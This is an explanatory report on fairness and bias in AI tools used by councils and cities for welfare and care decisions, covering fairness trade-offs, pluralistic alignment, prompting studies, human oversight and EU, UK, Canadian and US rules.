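Even with more time, the team could not have made Smart Check fair by every measure, because the share of applications that really need investigation (the base rate) can differ between groups. In this invented example, two groups have 100 applicants each, and the model finds three quarters of the faulty applications in each group.

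| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 20 | 40 |
| Correctly flagged | 15 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 25% | 25% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 5% | 10% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 6.3% | 16.7% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people in group B are twice as likely to face a needless investigation. The city could equalise that risk by wrongly flagging only five people in group B. Then 14% of the flags in group B would be wrong, compared with 25% in group A, so flags would no longer be equally reliable in both groups.

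The conflict follows from the definitions. If b is the base rate, w the share of flags that are wrong and c the share of faulty applications the model finds, then

share of sound applications wrongly flagged = b/(1 − b) × w/(1 − w) × c

Suppose a model flags the same share of the people it should flag in two groups, and the same share of the people it shouldn't. If the proportion of people who should be flagged differs between the groups, the share of flags that are correct must also differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

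Before Amsterdam's pilot, reweighting largely equalised the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, but it widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. That is true of making every measure equal, but some improvements don't require such a trade-off. If wrongful flags in the example fell from 5 and 10 to 1 and 2, the difference in burden would shrink from five points to one, and flags would still be equally reliable for both groups. But that would take a more accurate model, which reweighting doesn't usually produce. The base rates are also uncertain because they depend on what investigators decided to call an error.

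### Changing the model

Developers of language models can recruit a wider range of raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related requests. The raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, and men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained seven fairly small models on the ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating, though it may also have given the models more examples to learn from.

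Wider recruitment won't help much if the answers raters compare are too similar. If both sample answers suggest a befriender, raters who would prefer the bus can't show it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that models' usual answers are too similar to reveal many common preferences, and that deliberately varied answers make those preferences easier to learn.

Pluralistic alignment, another approach, trains or directs models to represent people's different values instead of one average preference. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

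- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers, such as expanding car-free streets broadly, expanding them with exemptions or leaving access as it is.
- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully following a chosen perspective, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a particular population does. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, the model should give that answer half the time.

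For an officer wondering what might help with Mrs Ellis's loneliness, the first form is probably the most useful, because it would present both the bus and the befriender. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that choosing badly can create false balance. The evidence is also thin. Only four of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed met their criteria for testing this form against real people's views, and none of the four tested it separately for different countries or social groups. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give several views, whereas an earlier system combined the outputs of several models.

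The steerable form suits a council that has adopted a policy, such as helping the most vulnerable first. But a model can give the right answers without following the policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one area it tested, models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's. A council should therefore test the model on cases where following the policy would lead to a different answer from the one the model usually gives.

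The distributional form can be written as

P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_people(y | x, g)

where y is an answer, x the question and g the population. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it makes little sense for individual advice. If 60% of people favour befrienders and 40% favour the bus, Mrs Ellis's options would depend on which answer the model happened to give that day.

Ordinary post-training makes this form harder to achieve. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that such training worsened calibration in all ten comparisons for two model families. The paper's own training method gave the best calibration in nine of 15 comparisons.

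A good overall match can also hide serious errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still predicts the correct overall share of 50%. Even a perfect match may not be desirable. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that existing opinions partly reflect inequality, so copying them can repeat past exclusion.

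### Changing the request

A council that can't retrain a model can still put more information in its prompt. In cultural prompting, the user names a country and asks the model to answer as someone who lives there. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested this with ten survey questions whose answers place each country on a two-dimensional map of values. They measured the distance between a model's position and that of the country's real respondents. They also used software to search for a better instruction, choosing it with one set of countries and testing it on another. The table shows average distances, so lower is better. The last column uses the search method that did best overall.

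| Model | No country | Country named | Instruction found by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country takes only one sentence and reduced the average distance by 29% to 56%, but it didn't help everywhere. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), the same technique brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of 71% of countries and territories. The model's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland, which was already only 0.20, rose to 2.43. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) likewise found an overall improvement in seven of eight models, but unexpectedly poor results for France.

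The way a prompt mentions a country also matters. Wedgwood and colleagues compared several wordings on 101 questions, scoring the gap between a model's answers and people's answers from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible gap). Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from a country reduced the average gap only from 0.343 to 0.336, while asking it to predict how someone from that country would answer reduced it to 0.270. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, but made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap could not have fallen to zero, because each model gave one answer while people disagreed. If 62% of people choose one option on an unordered list, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.38.

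These gains were largest on religion and other subjects where countries clearly differ. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict, and so were Britain, Canada and the United States. For Britain, prediction brought GPT-5.4 only 0.01 closer and moved Qwen3 further away. An officer in Newcastle would therefore gain little by adding "in Britain" to a request. Naming the country may also bring out stereotypes, and Wedgwood and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave stereotyped reasons for their answers.

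None of these studies tested advice about care. For such advice, giving the model local facts is probably more useful than giving it a nationality. The officer can tell it that Mrs Ellis's village has no bus, attach a current list of services and state the council's priorities. In the counselling study, concrete facts usually reduced the effect of a social label. The officer can also ask for one answer that treats loneliness as a personal problem and another that treats it as a transport problem. Asking for several answers at once restored much of the models' variety in creative writing. But each extra answer takes time to read, and the model can still leave out a framing it rarely produces.

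### Changing how staff use the answer

Officers could write down their own judgement before they see the tool's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which judging first gave trainee teachers some protection against bad advice. It also describes a risk that people will cling to their first answer when the advice is good.

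AI advice can still influence people who make their own judgement first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own estimates put an average weight of 0.51 on AI advice, and it influenced them more under time pressure. A council that introduces this step without allowing time for it may therefore lose some of the benefit.

The tool should give its assessment before the officer enters theirs. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI advice for clinicians, examined a sample of 58 cases. The AI system's answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it received the clinician's view first, and in 3% when it answered independently. An officer who types "I think she needs a befriender, do you agree?" may get their own view repeated back and mistake it for a second opinion.

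The council could also have the tool describe a case instead of recommending an action, but in the crisis-line experiment this reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad.

If the source notes stayed visible, the officer could check each sentence of a summary against what Mrs Ellis said, much as Allegheny's workers could check a score against the family's records. But linking each sentence to its source is better for catching invented facts than omitted ones, because an omitted fact has no sentence to link. To notice that a summary left out Mrs Ellis's fear of the bath, the officer would need the full transcript, or at least a list of the passages the summary did not use.

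### What people can change at the start

All these remedies assume that the institution has chosen the right problem. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 but did not present it to its Participation Council, a 15-member group that included benefit recipients and advocates, until autumn 2021. The council persuaded the city to use fewer data items and leave out age, but it could not change Smart Check's purpose. In March 2022, the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that checking every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

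If the members had joined in 2019, they could have questioned whether the city needed a fraud model at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, suggested an algorithm to find people who, like Mrs Ellis's neighbour, were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Adjusting a fraud model's weights could not turn it into such a tool, because its training data cover only people who applied.

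*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to hold this discussion before development starts. The researchers developed it over eight months with 32 people from four American public agencies and three advocacy groups, including managers, developers and frontline workers. It contains 132 questions about a proposed tool's goals, its social and legal effects, the limits of its data and how the agency would govern it. The discussion can end in a decision not to build the tool. The agencies were still planning to pilot the guidebook, so the study can't show whether it leads to better decisions.

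*Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why agencies leave people out. It draws on interviews with 16 people who made or influenced decisions about AI at three American agencies. Many had little experience of community outreach and did not know which groups to approach, how to build lasting relationships with them or how to deal with differences in power. Contracts gave suppliers little reason to be open about how they had built and tested their tools. Some staff feared that a tool's output could be used as evidence against the agency in court. Managers also tried to convince frontline workers of a tool's value, sometimes without understanding their objections.

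Only three of the 19 agencies the researchers identified took part, so other agencies may have different reasons. But these obstacles suggest an invitation to a meeting won't be enough. Agencies may need staff with outreach skills and contracts that let them answer residents' questions.

Safeguards added later may not win people over. A study summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition to it.

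### Counting the costs

The remedies require work from different people. Specialists can reweight the data once for each version of a model, while officers have to make a first judgement in every case. If that takes five minutes and a council does 3,000 assessments a year, its officers will spend 250 hours a year on it. Reading several framings and checking sources takes more time, and tired officers may not do either properly.

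Some remedies also require more personal data. Amsterdam left nationality out of its model but still needed nationality data to calculate the weights and test the results. An officer who adds details about Mrs Ellis's village and family may get better advice, but the supplier's system then processes more information about her.

A remedy can raise or lower accuracy. Adding the right facts should raise it, but the software's instruction made Llama 3.3 less accurate than just naming the country did. Institutions therefore have to test each remedy on their own cases, including those the tool already handled well.

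A city can also decide not to use a tool. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. If the projected savings had been real, the city would have recovered the money in under three months, but it got no working system. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled a colleague's suggestion that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally.

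Stopping was not neutral either, because the city went back to caseworkers whose biases it had measured but not corrected. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

Mrs Ellis's council could choose a middle option, keeping the transcription but turning off the summaries and suggested actions. Her colleague would still get a full record of the visit without typing, but someone would have to read it.

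## What do laws and official guidance require?

Whether the council chooses transcripts, summaries or suggested actions can also affect which rules apply. Some governments regulate any software that helps with a decision, while others exempt software that only prepares material for it.

| Rules | Who has to follow them | Do they cover a tool that only summarises? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and public bodies, from December 2027 | Usually not, according to draft guidelines |
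| Britain's public sector equality duty | Public bodies | Yes |
| England's social care guidance | Mainly councils, but it has no legal force | Yes |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Probably, if it assists a decision about a person |
| US order on "woke AI" | Federal agencies that buy AI | Yes, if it uses a language model |

### The EU's high-risk category

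The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The Act doesn't bind an English council, but it would apply if Mrs Ellis lived in Ireland.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that divides limited hours of home care among eligible people is high-risk. So is one that flags benefit applications for a fraud check, as Amsterdam's did, even if a case handler then takes over. But a system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, provided that nobody uses its output to decide who gets that care. These duties might therefore not apply to a tool for finding people like Mrs Ellis's neighbour.

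A system stays in the category even when a person makes the final decision, but a supplier can claim an exemption if the system doesn't materially influence decisions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

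There is no exemption for profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health. A score for Mrs Ellis's risk of going into a care home would almost certainly count as profiling.

### When is a summary exempt?

One of the Commission's examples closely resembles Mrs Ellis's assessment. A system transcribes a conversation between a case handler and an applicant, then writes a summary used to help decide whether the applicant is eligible. The Commission considers this exempt because the case handler was there and can check the summary. It also exempts summaries of medical reports if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports.

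Mrs Ellis's case doesn't quite fit the exemption. Her colleague was at the visit and checked the draft, but the officer who will decide was not there and reads only the summary. However, the classification depends on the purpose the supplier states for the tool, including in its instructions. A supplier that tells staff to check every summary could probably claim the exemption, even if some staff spend only two minutes checking.

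The draft also seems inconsistent. It says that a system which labels information "useful" or "less useful" is making a value judgement, which is more than a narrow procedural task. In an example about visa files, the system must not filter out or hide documents. But any summary of an eleven-year file leaves out most of it, which requires a judgement about which parts are useful. In Rickman's study, Gemma's summaries omitted more of the health problems in women's records than in men's. If such omissions change the care people get, the summaries do influence decisions. Nobody has measured whether this happens, so the exemption rests on an untested assumption that it doesn't.

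Suggested actions are a clearer case because the Commission regards a specific recommendation about a person as too influential to count as preparatory work. It also treats linked features as a single system, so an exempt summary loses its exemption if another feature uses it to recommend a care package. Turning off the suggestions could therefore take a tool out of the high-risk category.

Suppliers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasons, register the system and show their reasons to national authorities on request. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines, but the European Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that the final version was due by the end of the year.

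### What a high-risk system requires

Article 10 of the Act sets requirements for data that address several of the ways a score can go wrong. Suppliers must state what they assume the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A supplier that used past hours of care as a proxy for need would have to say so, which would at least let someone object. Suppliers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people's health or rights, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. They must also allow for the place where people will use the system, which should include villages that few carers will travel to.

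These are good questions, but Article 10 does not specify which definition of need is right. The article is also harder to apply to a language model, because a company that builds a tool on another company's model may know little about the original training text.

Testing for bias sometimes requires sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health. The Act originally permitted only suppliers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose. As Osborne Clarke's copy shows, the 2026 amendments extended this permission to other suppliers and to organisations that use AI. The new permission does not oblige them to look for bias. They can use sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary and no other data would do, and they must delete it afterwards.

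Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias, a risk the article mentions particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations. But awareness may not be enough, since warnings did not protect people from biased writing assistants in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many mistakes overseers catch.

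The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures that support its development.

Under Article 27, a public body must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. This requirement comes closest to making a council consider whether to use the tool at all. But the article doesn't require the council to consult residents, and Amsterdam's experience suggests that residents may raise objections officials have missed.

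The training duty still applies to an exempt summary tool, but Articles 10, 14 and 27 do not. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies. A score for home care or benefits is normally a stand-alone system, so the earlier date applies. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Because the high-risk duties have not started, there is no evidence yet of how well institutions comply with them.

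### England's equality duty and care guidance

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the Equality Act 2010 covers many of the same issues. Its public sector equality duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality when they carry out their functions. The duty covers age, sex, disability and race, among other characteristics, and has no exemption for preparatory work. Living in a village is not a protected characteristic, so the villagers' three-hour shortfall would be easier to challenge if it also affected a protected group, such as older people.

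The Court of Appeal applied the duty to software in 2020, in a case that Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police over facial recognition. It ruled that the force had breached the duty by never satisfying itself that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias, though it did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but this did not excuse the force. By the same reasoning, Mrs Ellis's council probably can't rely on a supplier's word that its summaries treat women and men alike.

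However, the duty concerns how a public body reaches a decision, so a council could find a small gap, consider it seriously and lawfully keep the tool.

The national guidance is more specific about AI but has less force. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly with the health department on 20 November, is non-statutory and aimed mainly at councils. The Department of Health and Social Care's accompanying press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), describes principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. In it, Isabelle Trowler, chief social worker at the Department for Education, says organisations must take responsibility for governing AI use, while practitioners' judgement stays central.

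The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), published earlier, on 29 September, is guidance for organisations that provide care. It warns that there is little evidence that generative AI can write truly personalised care plans, and tells care staff to review any AI-written plan for accuracy. That review should catch an invented fall, but an accurate plan can still leave out Mrs Ellis's wish for company. The guidance also describes AI sensors as able to "think independently", much like a human, which does little to encourage staff to question an alert.

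Some official advice goes further on bias. The UK government's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) has chapters on bias mitigation, testing and procurement, but it is for councils that develop tools for children's services. The Government Digital Service's *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, a draft page for government staff, tells them to check that AI outputs treat groups fairly and avoid stereotypes. An officer can check for stereotypes by reading the outputs carefully, but checking for fair treatment would take a counterfactual swap.

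### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so an AI tool whose summary an official relies on would probably count. The EU, by contrast, can exempt a system because it merely assists.

Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels of impact. The department must also test the data for unintended bias, monitor the results and publish the assessment. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a single exemption can remove almost all of the duties that apply to a tool. The directive doesn't bind the provinces, however, which run most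 home care.

### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideologically neutral" models don't manipulate their answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

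Supporters argue that the government shouldn't pay for models that put ideology before accuracy. The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the order imposes the government's own viewpoint and could discourage companies from reducing bias. The order's text gives the critics some support, because DEI is the only dogma it names and it objects to concepts including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism".

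Both sides mostly argue about deliberate choices, but much of the bias in advice about need seems to be unintended. As far as anyone knows, Google did not intend Gemma to leave out women's health problems, and no developer intended four models to cut Spain's pensions. The order's truth-seeking principle might cover a misleading summary, but the order contains no test for one.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, told agencies to write both principles into their contracts for language models. It also told them to get basic documentation from suppliers, along with a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The order binds agencies until a president revokes it or a court blocks it.

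An April 2025 memo from the same office is more relevant to decisions about individuals. It requires testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight when AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or access to services. An agency could argue that an AI summary is only background, so the requirements don't apply. Neither document covers the child-welfare scores in Allegheny and Colorado, because counties are not federal agencies.

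### What institutions do in practice

Public records of these tools are incomplete. Records under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard describe a tool, its purpose and the human checks on it. Central departments must publish them, but councils can choose whether to, so Newcastle's is voluntary. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the whole public sector had published only 33 records by January 2025. In Canada, researchers led by Joanna Redden counted about 300 federal uses of AI in 2024, far more than the number of published impact assessments. But many of those uses don't involve decisions about individuals, so the gap doesn't show how many departments broke the rules.

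Institutions have also been unsure what the rules are. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, research for the profession's regulator, found that the lack of a national framework had left many social workers and employers uncertain how they could use AI. The November guidance may help. A month earlier, Lepone (2026), in *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds*, reported that care leaders in a survey named unclear governance requirements as their greatest challenge. They had to check AI output for bias, accuracy and completeness, although few had much formal training. Only 26 people took part, so the survey is weak evidence of how common these problems are.

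Evaluations are often narrow too. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that Ada Lovelace Institute researchers called current evaluation frameworks "limited" because they put efficiency ahead of results for people. Yet the government promoted its own guidance with a Swindon pilot that reported a 63% cut in administrative time. The average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30, and write-up time fell from four hours to an hour and a half.

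The press release presents the shorter conversation as a benefit, and it may be one if staff used to spend an hour of each visit typing. But it could also mean that people had less time to explain what they needed, and the press release gives no figures on missed needs, bias or the care people received. To check whether shorter conversations lead to missed needs, Swindon could compare the needs recorded in short and long conversations with similar residents.

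Human oversight has the same problem. Councils require staff to check drafts, but a signature shows only that someone approved the summary. Social Work Today reports that frontline social workers were often responsible for accuracy, without shared standards for when to use the tools. A regulator could ask councils to show how many omissions their staff catch in practice summaries.
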